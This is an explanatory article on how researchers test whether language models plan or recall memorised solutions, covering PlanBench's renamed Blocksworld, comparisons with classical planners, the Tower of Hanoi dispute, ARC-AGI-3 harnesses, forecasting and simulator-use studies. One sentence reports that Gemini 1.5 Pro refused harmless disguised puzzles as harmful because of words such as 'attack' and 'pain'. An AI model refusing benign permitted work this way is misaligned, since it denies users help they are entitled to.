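A language model that was trained on many solutions to a puzzle may be able to solve it without working anything out. To remove that advantage, researchers alter familiar problems, for example by renaming everything in them, changing their rules or making them larger. Many of these studies use problems from classical planning, a branch of computer science in which software can generate thousands of problems, solve them and check any proposed answer.

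### A planning problem with three blocks

In a classical planning problem, the solver has complete information and every action works as described. A state is a list of the facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the solver can use it, and effects, which are facts it adds to the list or deletes from it:

> an action is possible in a state if the state contains all its preconditions
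>
> new state = old state − deleted facts + added facts

The problem also specifies a start state and a goal, which is a set of facts. A plan is a sequence of possible actions that leads from the start state to a state where all the goal facts are true.

The most common example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it.

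| Action | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is clear, X is on the table, the hand is empty | The hand holds X | All three preconditions |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is clear, X is on the table, the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, Y is clear | X is on Y, X is clear, the hand is empty | Both preconditions |
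| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, X is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds X, Y is clear | All three preconditions |

Suppose a red block is on a blue one, and an orange block is beside them on the table. The goal is to have blue on orange and orange on red. Doing one half of the goal at a time doesn't work. If the solver puts orange on red first, blue is stuck at the bottom. If the solver uncovers blue and puts blue on orange first, it can't then move orange onto red. The shortest plan has six steps and starts by moving red to the table, although the table isn't part of the goal.

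A program can check a plan by replaying it. It starts with the list of facts, checks each action's preconditions against the list, and then updates the list. If a plan began with "pick up blue", the checker would reject it because blue isn't clear. At the end, the checker looks for the goal facts in the list. It accepts any valid plan, including one with unnecessary steps, and the check doesn't show how the solver found the plan.

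### The same problem in disguise

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned such problems into about 26,250 prompts for language models. In the ordinary version, a prompt explains the rules of Blocksworld in plain English. A version called Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same rules but replaces their terms with misleading words. A clear block is a "province", a block on the table is a "planet", an empty hand is "harmony" and holding a block is "pain". A block "craves" the block it sits on.

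With red, blue and orange as objects a, b and c, the goal above becomes "b craves c, and c craves a". The plan is then:

| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack red from blue | Feast a from b |
| 2 | Put down red | Succumb a |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c |
| 4 | Stack orange on red | Overcome c from a |
| 5 | Pick up blue | Attack b |
| 6 | Stack blue on orange | Overcome b from c |

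Changing the names does not change the logical problem. Unstacking the red block from the blue block requires that red is on blue, red is clear and the hand is empty. The renamed action, "feast", requires that object a craves object b, a is a province and harmony holds. The start state contains these three facts under either set of names, and the action deletes all three. The other actions also match, so a plan is valid in one version exactly when its translation is valid in the other. A classical planner, a program that searches for plans using only the formal description, treats names as arbitrary labels.

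This kind of disguise is older than language models. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the 1998 International Planning Competition, where Drew McDermott introduced it to check that the competing programs didn't depend on knowing particular kinds of problem.

### From GPT-4 to o1-preview

In the 2023 study by Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, each with three to five blocks. It solved 1 of the 600 when the names in the problems were replaced with misleading words, and none when they were replaced with random strings. With a solved example in the prompt, it solved 26 of the problems with misleading names and 12 of those with random strings. The researchers concluded that GPT-4's successes on the ordinary problems probably came from pattern matching, because a model that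 reasons should still be able to solve the problems after the names change.

Fifty people each tried one ordinary problem. Thirty-nine found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. Nobody tested people on the disguised version, so we don't know how much worse they would have done.

Other results in *PlanBench* suggest that GPT-4 had difficulties more basic than planning. When the prompt listed the actions to carry out and asked only for the resulting state, GPT-4 was right on 191 of 600 ordinary problems. In another test, the prompt contained a solved problem and then the same problem with its goals listed in a different order. GPT-4 could have copied the plan, but it failed on 139 of 600 problems.

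Even a correct plan may come from a routine. In one printed example, red was on blue, yellow was on orange, and the goal was to put orange on red. GPT-4 moved yellow and then red to the table, and then put orange on red. The checker accepted the plan, although moving red was unnecessary. A solver that always put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up would produce the same plan. That routine solves every solvable Blocksworld problem without comparing alternatives, and it even gives the shortest plan for the three-block problem above.

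OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did much better on the same 600 problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that it solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 per cent of those with misleading names. With new random names and a formal description instead of plain English, it solved 37.3 per cent. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all of them in about an eighth of a second each, while o1-preview took between 40 and 111 seconds on average.

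The gains were smaller on harder problems. The model o1-preview solved about 24 per cent of 110 ordinary problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 small problems unsolvable by adding an impossible goal. The model recognised 27 of them as unsolvable and wrote a full plan for 54. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), an earlier note on the same model, had described its gains as neither general nor robust.

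### Comparison with classical planners

Fast Downward's perfect score shows that those 600 problems are easy for a planner. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated harder ones, with 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each language model had one attempt per problem and no tools. For comparison, they ran LAMA, a strong classical planner, on a single processor core for up to 30 minutes per problem. For the disguised version, they replaced all names with random strings.

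GPT-5 solved 205 of the 360 ordinary problems and LAMA solved 204. When the problems were disguised, GPT-5's score fell to 152, while LAMA's couldn't change. DeepSeek R1's score fell from 157 to 93, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only from 155 to 146.

In a 2026 revision, retitled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa and colleagues added newer models and a second planner, Scorpion Maidu, alongside LAMA. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 ordinary problems, more than either planner. It solved 231 disguised ones, more than LAMA but three fewer than Scorpion Maidu.

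The table gives the share of problems solved. The problems in the first two rows are much smaller than those in the others, so the drops are easier to compare than the scores.

| System | Problems | Ordinary names | Disguised | Type of disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 600 in Blocksworld | 35% | 0.2% | Misleading words |
| o1-preview | The same 600 | 98% | 53% | Misleading words |
| DeepSeek R1 | 360 in eight domains | 44% | 26% | Random strings |
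| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same 360 | 43% | 41% | Random strings |
| GPT-5 | The same 360 | 57% | 42% | Random strings |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same 360 | 68% | 64% | Random strings |
| LAMA | The same 360 | 57% | 57% | Random strings |
| Scorpion Maidu | The same 360 | 65% | 65% | Random strings |

When the names changed, GPT-4 lost nearly all its successes, o1-preview a little under half, GPT-5 about a quarter and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6 per cent. The best models can now solve planning problems under unfamiliar names, though in 2023 it was reasonable to say that language models could not.

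The totals combine very different results across domains. GPT-5 solved 14 of the 45 problems about planetary rovers and LAMA solved 34. In Spanner, GPT-5 solved all 45 and LAMA solved 15. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with disguised names in some domains but better in others, including Blocksworld, where it solved 28 problems instead of 21. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the models made only one attempt at each of the 45 problems in a domain.

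Spanner resembles the tests in which apes saved tools. An agent walks along a one-way path, passing spanners on the way to a gate where it has to tighten some nuts. Each spanner works only once, and the agent can't go back for more. It could count the nuts and work out how many spanners it will need, or it could follow the rule "pick up every spanner you pass", which solves every problem in the domain. GPT-5's perfect score could therefore come from planning or from following that rule.

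### What a drop under renaming shows

A drop in performance after renaming shows that a model depends on the names in some way, which can happen for several reasons. The newest experiment, in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026), isolates the effect of names well. Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, was given the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, each time with a larger share of the names replaced by meaningless strings.

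| Share of names replaced | Problems solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| A quarter | 25 |
| Half | 19 |
| Three quarters | 15 |
| All | 16 |

With so few problems, only the overall decline is informative. The model always attempted a plan, and the additional failures came from malformed actions and actions with unmet preconditions. Because renaming left the shortest plans unchanged, Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole decline to how easily the model can interpret the vocabulary. That conclusion fits the experiment's design but doesn't explain why the vocabulary matters.

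Familiar words may trigger a trained routine. A model trained on many Blocksworld solutions may have learned that "stack" usually follows "pick up", and may write steps in that order without checking what they lead to. It would not have learned such an order for "overcome" and "attack", the disguised names for the same actions.

Another possibility is that the disguise makes the problem harder to read. The solver has to keep about ten unfamiliar meanings in mind while planning, and a mistake about one of them can ruin an otherwise sound plan. GPT-4's scores suggest that presentation matters a great deal even without a disguise. With no solved example, it solved 210 ordinary problems in plain English but only 106 in formal notation, even though the formal version kept the familiar names.

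More reasoning should help a model that has difficulty reading the disguised problems, but it should do little for one that only repeats familiar solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept most of its score under the disguise but wrote substantially more reasoning for the disguised problems it solved. *EvoPlan* (2026), which describes a robot-planning system built around language models, reports a similar effect. With Qwen3-32B, misleading names made the reasoning longer, and the system needed a larger reasoning budget to beat a rival method's 70 per cent. With gpt-oss-120b, it needed a smaller budget. These results support the reading explanation for at least some models.

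Names also carry useful hints. A reader who sees "on the table" knows that the block is resting somewhere and that the hand isn't holding it. The formal rules are in the prompt, so a solver doesn't strictly need these hints, but they make it possible to notice mistakes without consulting the rules. A person who solves a problem about blocks but fails on a disguised version about provinces and pain hasn't necessarily memorised the first solution. They may have used general knowledge of physical objects to work out consequences, which is flexible anticipation, and the disguise makes that knowledge much harder to apply.

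Misleading words can cause failures unrelated to planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery Blocksworld prompts on the grounds that a response would be harmful, probably because the prompts contain words such as "attack" and "pain".

Experimenters could separate some of these explanations by first asking about single actions, such as what is true after "attack c" in a given state. If a model answers these questions correctly in the disguised vocabulary but still can't produce a plan, trouble understanding the wording is unlikely to be the main problem. Experimenters could also give the disguised problems to people. If people's scores dropped by a similar amount, that would suggest that a drop is a poor sign of memorisation.

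### Contamination and familiar structure

A model that does well on a disguised problem may have seen the disguise in training. Mystery Blocksworld's wording, problems and problem-generating software have been public for years, so the o1 study also tested new random names. o1-preview's score fell from 52.8 per cent on Mystery Blocksworld to 37.3 per cent on the new version, as we would expect if it had seen the older wording in training. But the new version also used formal notation and meaningless strings instead of English words, so the lower score isn't clear evidence of contamination.

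Comparing old and new editions of a test can give better evidence, especially when people have taken both. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. People scored higher on the 2025 edition, which suggests that it was easier, but language models scored lower. One explanation is that the 2024 problems had entered the models' training data.

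Corrêa and colleagues generated new problems, which makes memorised answers very unlikely. But a model may still have learned a general procedure, as with the two-step task. Blocksworld has been a standard example in planning research for decades, and the routine of putting every block on the table works for any new arrangement. Developers can also generate as many practice problems as they want, disguised or not, and reward a model whenever the checker accepts its plan, but they seldom disclose whether they do this.

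A model could then decode the disguise before planning. It might notice that one action requires "province", "planet" and "harmony" and deletes all three, recognise this as picking up a block, translate the problem back into Blocksworld and apply a routine it already has. Corrêa and colleagues found that models can recognise disguised domains from their structure. Solving a problem this way takes considerable skill and can't be done with a routine tied to particular words, but the planning step may still be routine.

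To rule out this route, researchers need problems with unfamiliar structures as well as unfamiliar names. Suppose the prompt adds a green block on the table and a rule that the red block must never touch the table. Red is on blue, orange is on the table, and the goal is to put blue on orange. The usual routine fails at its second step because it puts red on the table. The solver has to put red on green instead, then pick up blue and stack it on orange. This plan is no longer than the usual one, so it would be hard to attribute a failure to the length of the answer.

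### Changing the rules

Renaming keeps the solution the same, whereas a counterfactual task changes a basic assumption so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. For example, 35 + 27 is 62 in base ten but 63 in base nine, because the solver carries at nine instead of ten. A model that has learned how carrying works can adapt, but one that has learned only base-ten sums will tend to answer 62.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, compared ordinary and counterfactual versions of 11 tasks. GPT-4 and other models had some success on the counterfactual versions but consistently did much worse than on the ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues took this as evidence that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures specific to the usual conditions. Because these results are from 2023, they are weak evidence about current models.

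A similar dispute arose over analogies between strings of letters. If "abcd" becomes "abce", then "ijkl" should become "ijkm", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Critics tested models with a shuffled alphabet, in which a different letter came next, and argued that the models' failures undermined earlier claims about their reasoning. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* with evidence that language models can solve these altered problems too.

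A lower score on a counterfactual task is ambiguous in the same way as a lower score under renaming. People also find base nine harder, since they have to suppress a habit and keep track of the new rule. The errors are more informative than the score. Answering 62 suggests the model followed its usual procedure, while answering 64 suggests it tried the new one and made a mistake.

PlanBench includes a test that changes the situation partway through a plan. The prompt describes a Blocksworld plan up to a point where the hand is holding a block, followed by an unexpected change that leaves the block on top of another one. The model must then produce a new plan. GPT-4 succeeded on 289 of 600 problems, compared with 206 when it had to plan from the beginning. Part of the work was sometimes already done when the change occurred, so the higher score doesn't show that GPT-4 was better at adapting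 than at planning.

In all these tests, the prompt states the new rule or the change. A harder test would require the solver to discover the rules by acting, as in the games of ARC-AGI-3.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple made four puzzles larger without changing their rules. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without written reasoning, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They analysed 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, and allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to about 64,000 tokens.

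One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third. The solver may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767.

Across the four puzzles, models without written reasoning did as well as or better than reasoning models on the smallest sizes. Reasoning models did better on medium sizes, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were far below their token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

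The Tower of Hanoi is an odd test of that claim because its solution is a well-known routine. To move n disks, a solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then moves the n − 1 on top of it. A solver using this routine never has to search, but it has to repeat the procedure for hundreds of moves without an error. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving the models an explicit algorithm did not help. It should have helped if their main weakness was finding a plan, so this suggests that they had trouble executing a long procedure exactly.

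*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects to how they scored long answers. If a model can't correct mistakes and each token has probability p of being right, the chance that all T tokens are right is

> P(all correct) = p^T

For 10,000 tokens, the chance is about 37 per cent if p is 0.9999, but less than 0.005 per cent if p is 0.999. A sudden collapse can therefore come from a small, constant error rate. But models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the formula is only a rough guide.

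Solutions to the largest puzzles may also exceed the token limit. If each move takes ten tokens, the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000. The limit can't directly explain failures on much smaller puzzles, or why models wrote less reasoning when they had plenty of tokens left. But a model might stop early because it has calculated that the full answer would be too long. The checker would count the short answer as a failure, even though stopping early would be a form of anticipation.

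The river-crossing puzzle had a more serious flaw. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three people whenever there were more than three pairs. The *Comment* points out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat of this size, so the models scored zero on problems that couldn't be solved. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also found that the experiments included unsolvable cases. A plan checker can't reveal this mistake because it rejects every answer to an unsolvable problem, but an exhaustive search would have. The o1 study included unsolvable problems on purpose and gave credit for recognising them.

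The results for six or more pairs therefore provide no evidence about planning. The Tower of Hanoi results describe how those models performed under those conditions, but they don't show a fixed limit on language models. In the comparison with classical planners, newer models wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps, including one of 1,729. If every step had the same independent chance of being right, a model would need about 99.96 per cent accuracy per step to have an even chance of getting all 1,729 steps right.

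Even a very long plan may require little foresight. In Miconic, one of the competition domains, an elevator has to take passengers to their floors. A solver can plan each passenger's trip separately by sending the elevator to the passenger's floor, letting the passenger in, sending the elevator to the destination and letting the passenger out. Repeating these four steps for 400 passengers gives a valid plan of up to 1,600 steps.

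## Unfamiliar games and forecasts of real events

Researchers can create new problems from scratch by inventing games and keeping them private, so that a model can't have seen the solutions. They can also ask about real events that haven't happened yet, so that nobody knows the answers.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of 135 small computer games described in the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). At release, the model was told in the prompt that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win and how to submit a move, but not what the controls do or what counts as winning.

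Each turn, the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or select a cell. Nothing changes until it acts, so quick reactions don't help.

Suppose a game shows a small blue square, a yellow bar and two matching shapes, one of them on its side. The player presses keys and discovers that they move the square, that touching the bar rotates one shape a quarter turn clockwise, and that the level ends when both shapes point the same way. This game is only an illustration, but an ARC-AGI-3 player has to make the same kinds of discoveries.

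The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also required each game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. To check whether two of their games differed enough, they looked for a single program that could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined. If they found one, the games were probably too alike. This check compares the games only with each other, so it can't measure how much they resemble a model's training data.

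Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. So its statement that people can solve all the games means that some people can solve each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people who were also playing for the first time:

> level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

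The human figure is roughly the median among people who completed the level. The ratio counts for at most 1.15, which limits the effect of one lucky shortcut. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A model can therefore complete many levels and still get a low score. For example, a model that completes only the first three levels, with twice the human number of actions, gets 0.25 for each, so its score for the game is 6/15 × 0.25, or 10 per cent.

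The public can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. It keeps the last 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and have mostly different rules.

### Scores during 2026

The table shows scores on the semi-private games. The Standard harness is the foundation's own, and the Provider Adapter uses memory features that a model's developer supplies.

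| Model | Time of result | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March release, as given in April | Standard | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Between March and July | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Even the results on the Standard harness aren't strictly comparable. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize changed its prompt around the time it tested Opus 4.8, explicitly inviting models to pass notes to their next turn, but didn't retest the six earlier models because of the cost. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), it tested Opus 5 at only one reasoning setting for lack of time. These differences are unlikely to explain a rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent, but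 they make the smaller increases harder to interpret.

### What the harness contributes

The dispute about harnesses began before GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared the models' recorded reasoning with a written strategy for each public game to find where the models went wrong. That work prompted OpenAI to examine attempts by its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

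OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion to the harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn, with less and less of the early evidence.

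OpenAI ran the public games while keeping the model's private reasoning between turns and using compaction, which summarises older material instead of dropping it. With these changes, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on those games.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the foundation's reply that official scores use a standard setup, with no provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. But the same setup can affect models unequally if developers trained some of them to rely on reasoning that the setup discards.

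For GPT-6 Astra, the foundation ran both harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each reasoning setting:

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. If the "none" setting really means that the model did no private reasoning, the adapter had no reasoning to preserve in that run, so much of the gain must have come from how the adapter kept the rest of the history.

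With the Standard harness, Astra also scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness passes on. A model that reasons briefly in private may write less in its reply and lose the reasoning it did in private.

A model deserves less credit for its score when the harness supplies part of the strategy. In early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent on a variant of one game without a special harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. On another game it scored 0.0 per cent with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the researchers had built such harnesses around a few public games, so people had probably contributed part of the strategy. According to ARC Prize, the Provider Adapter supplies memory but no advice about the games. Astra still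 had to discover the rules and goals of games that the foundation kept private.

We can therefore credit Astra with solving nearly all the games when it has a good memory of its own work. Human testers could also remember their thinking between moves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter. That is a reason not to rank companies by the 99.9 per cent result, but it doesn't explain how Astra solved the games.

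The Standard harness also tests whether the model can anticipate what it will need later. The model has to decide what to write down before it loses its current reasoning, much as the agent in the database example had to save a table before the old system disappeared. Poor choices about what to save may explain part of the gap between the harnesses, since a model might understand a game perfectly and still leave itself a useless note.

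### Planning, exploration or practice

A player can beat some levels by trying many actions until something works. The winner of a 2025 preview competition, which scored 12.58 per cent, used a small network that learned which actions would change the picture. The runner-up, which scored 6.71 per cent, built a map of the states it had encountered. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, both searched as much of the game as they could to find a winning combination.

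At the maximum setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average 51.7 per cent fewer per level. Blind search can't use so few actions on so many levels. But an efficient way of exploring could keep the number of actions low without much planning. For example, a model might have learned in training to press each key once, watch what moves and then touch every unusual object.

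The action counts could help separate these abilities. The foundation also estimates how many actions each level takes for a player who already knows the rules. The extra actions a player uses on a first attempt are roughly the ones spent on exploration. If a model explores a lot on the first level but stays close to the estimate on later levels that combine what it has learned, it is probably working out solutions. If it saves actions mainly on the first level, it may just have better exploration habits.

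Astra's notes provide more direct evidence. It developed a compact notation for the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it intended to make. In one game it wrote a plan to extend one mechanism, retract another, then shorten the first. A written plan doesn't prove that the model worked out the consequences, but Astra wrote this one for a game whose rules it had just discovered.

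In a separate harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, model moving patrols and check its predictions against what happened. Together these amount to model-based search. Most of the calculation may have happened in the programs rather than in the network, but the network determined what to simulate. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, because human testers could not run code.

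Training on similar games remains the hardest explanation to rule out, because developers can generate practice games just as they can generate Blocksworld problems. *ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence of something like this with earlier ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of grids and must find the rule that connects them. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the puzzles' colours although its prompt never mentioned ARC or listed the colours, so it had evidently been trained on a good deal of ARC material.

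Keeping games private doesn't prevent this kind of practice, although the private games seem to differ from the public ones. ARC Prize (2026) mentions a prize-winning competitor who found that results on the public games didn't predict the competition score well. Practice on a wide enough range of games could still prepare a model for both the public and private games.

A revaluation test would help here. In the illustrated game, each touch of the yellow bar turns the shape a quarter turn clockwise. Suppose that, without warning, the bar begins to turn shapes anticlockwise instead. After seeing this once, a player who works out consequences should touch the bar three times when the next shape needs a quarter turn clockwise. A player with a fixed solution would touch it once and then have to correct the mistake. As with the maze, success on several kinds of change would be better evidence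 than success on one.

ARC Prize acknowledges another limit of games like these. Unlike in real events, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and every level has a definite end.

### Forecasts that nobody can look up

A test about past events is easy to contaminate because the model may have trained on reports of what happened, or its search tool may return a page written afterwards. Live benchmarks avoid this by collecting forecasts before the answers exist. One such benchmark, ForecastBench from the Forecasting Research Institute, takes questions from prediction markets, forecasting websites and regularly updated data, records each model's probabilities by a deadline, and scores them once the outcomes are known.

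A standard measure for such forecasts is the Brier score:

> Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

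Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better. If events of some kind happen 70 per cent of the time, a forecaster who says 70 per cent averages 0.21, while one who says 90 per cent averages 0.25.

In ForecastBench's first published results, from 2024, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) did better than the best language models. Those models are now several generations old, so the result doesn't show how the models of late 2026 compare with expert forecasters. In live testing, a question about next year also takes a year to score, so the newest models always have the shortest record on long-range questions.

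A model can forecast an unknown outcome without reasoning in a new way. Suppose a question asks whether a central bank will leave its interest rate unchanged next month. A model can look up how often the bank has done so in the past and give that frequency as its forecast. The forecast may be excellent, but the same routine works for thousands of questions. If the model can see a prediction market, it can also do well by copying the current price.

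A good prediction score can be misleading. In *Thinking Ahead*, Gong, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave models a few seconds of video recorded from a car and asked what would happen next. GPT-5, which ranked first overall, answered 93 per cent of questions about lane changes correctly. Two versions of Qwen2.5-VL both scored exactly 97.5 per cent, perhaps because each kept giving the most common answer. On a question about the positions of other road users, five models all scored 14.43 per cent, which also suggests that they gave one answer throughout.

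### Why a good forecast is not preparation

Suppose an agent moving a database estimates a 10 per cent chance that it will need the old customer numbers after the system shuts down. Saving them takes one minute, and reconstructing them would take 50. Not saving them would add an average of 0.1 × 50 = 5 minutes of work, so the agent should save them even though it will probably never need them. If it states the right probability but doesn't save them, it still gets full credit on a forecasting test.

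The forecast doesn't have to be very accurate. At 5 per cent, the expected loss would be 2.5 minutes, and saving the numbers would still be right. Forecasts of 5 and 10 per cent would get different Brier scores, but this agent should do the same thing with either one.

To choose between actions, an agent needs to predict what would follow from each. Gong and colleagues included such questions, for example what would happen if the car turned left over the next three seconds. GPT-5 answered only 21 per cent of these correctly. Even these questions supplied the action, so the model didn't have to generate one or evaluate whether it was worth taking.

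Researchers can't answer such questions by waiting to see what happens, because the car didn't turn left. Gong and colleagues instead calculated the outcomes from recorded vehicle positions and a detailed map. Human experts agreed with 89 per cent of a sample of 150 answers. A live forecasting benchmark can't score predictions about the consequences of actions that nobody takes, but a planner has to compare those consequences with the ones it expects from the action it chooses.

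### Agents with a simulator they could consult

If poor prediction were the main obstacle to planning, an accurate simulator should help a great deal. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026) by giving agents access to a world model, here meaning a system that predicts what state an action will lead to. At each step, the agent could either act for real or try an action in the world model and see the predicted result.

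The researchers tested nine models that accept images, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. Four tasks required a series of actions: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm and solving Sokoban puzzles. In these tasks, the world model was a copy of the actual environment, so its predictions were accurate. The agents also answered questions about pictures with the help of a video generator, which was less reliable.

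In one condition the agents had no information about the simulator, in another they could use it but didn't have to, and in a third they had to use it before acting. The table gives average results on the four action tasks for five of the models. "Used it" means the agent ran at least one simulation during a task.

| Model | Used it when optional | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
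| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Six of the nine models did worse when the simulator was available, and only the two GPT-5 models improved on average. GPT-5 never used the simulator on the picture questions, where access to it made almost no difference to any model. When the researchers required simulation on the action tasks, average success fell on every task.

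Llama-4-Maverick's results show that a model can use a planning tool without planning. It consulted the simulator in nearly every task, as if by routine, and did worse. GPT-5 consulted it far less often but used it better in some tasks, and its score on the frozen lake task rose from 77 to 89 per cent. An agent that can already work out the result itself may also have good reason not to ask for a simulation.

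Qian and colleagues conclude that agents have trouble deciding when to simulate, interpreting the results and acting on them. They found that some agents replanned repeatedly without making progress. They used GPT-4o to help classify these failures, so the categories depend partly on another model's output.

They also found that agents that ran more simulations succeeded less often, but difficult tasks may have caused both the extra simulations and the failures. The procedure they describe also counts simulated actions as well as real ones towards the agent's step limit, so an agent that simulated every move could run out of steps before finishing. This might explain part of the decline when simulation was compulsory, even for an agent that understood every prediction.

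In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, private calculations and tool calls don't count as actions. Astra could test ideas in its own programs without lowering its score, and it did so effectively. It is also a much newer model than any of the nine. To find out which difference matters more, experimenters could give Astra the simulator from the January study and compare its results when simulations use up steps and when they don't.

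## Signs of planning inside the network

Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can look for planning directly, rather than inferring it from the model's actions. So far, most have tested for a limited form of planning, in which the model selects a later word before it writes the words that lead up to it.

### Reading and changing activations

When a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Unlike the weights, activations change with the text, so they can hold information about the current task. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list contains 4,096 numbers.

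A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to predict one piece of information from a model's activations. Suppose they give a model the openings of several hundred stories and ask it to add a sentence that introduces an animal. They record the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model has written anything, and note which animal it then writes about. They train the probe on some of the prompts and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts the animal better than guessing, the activations contain information about the animal.

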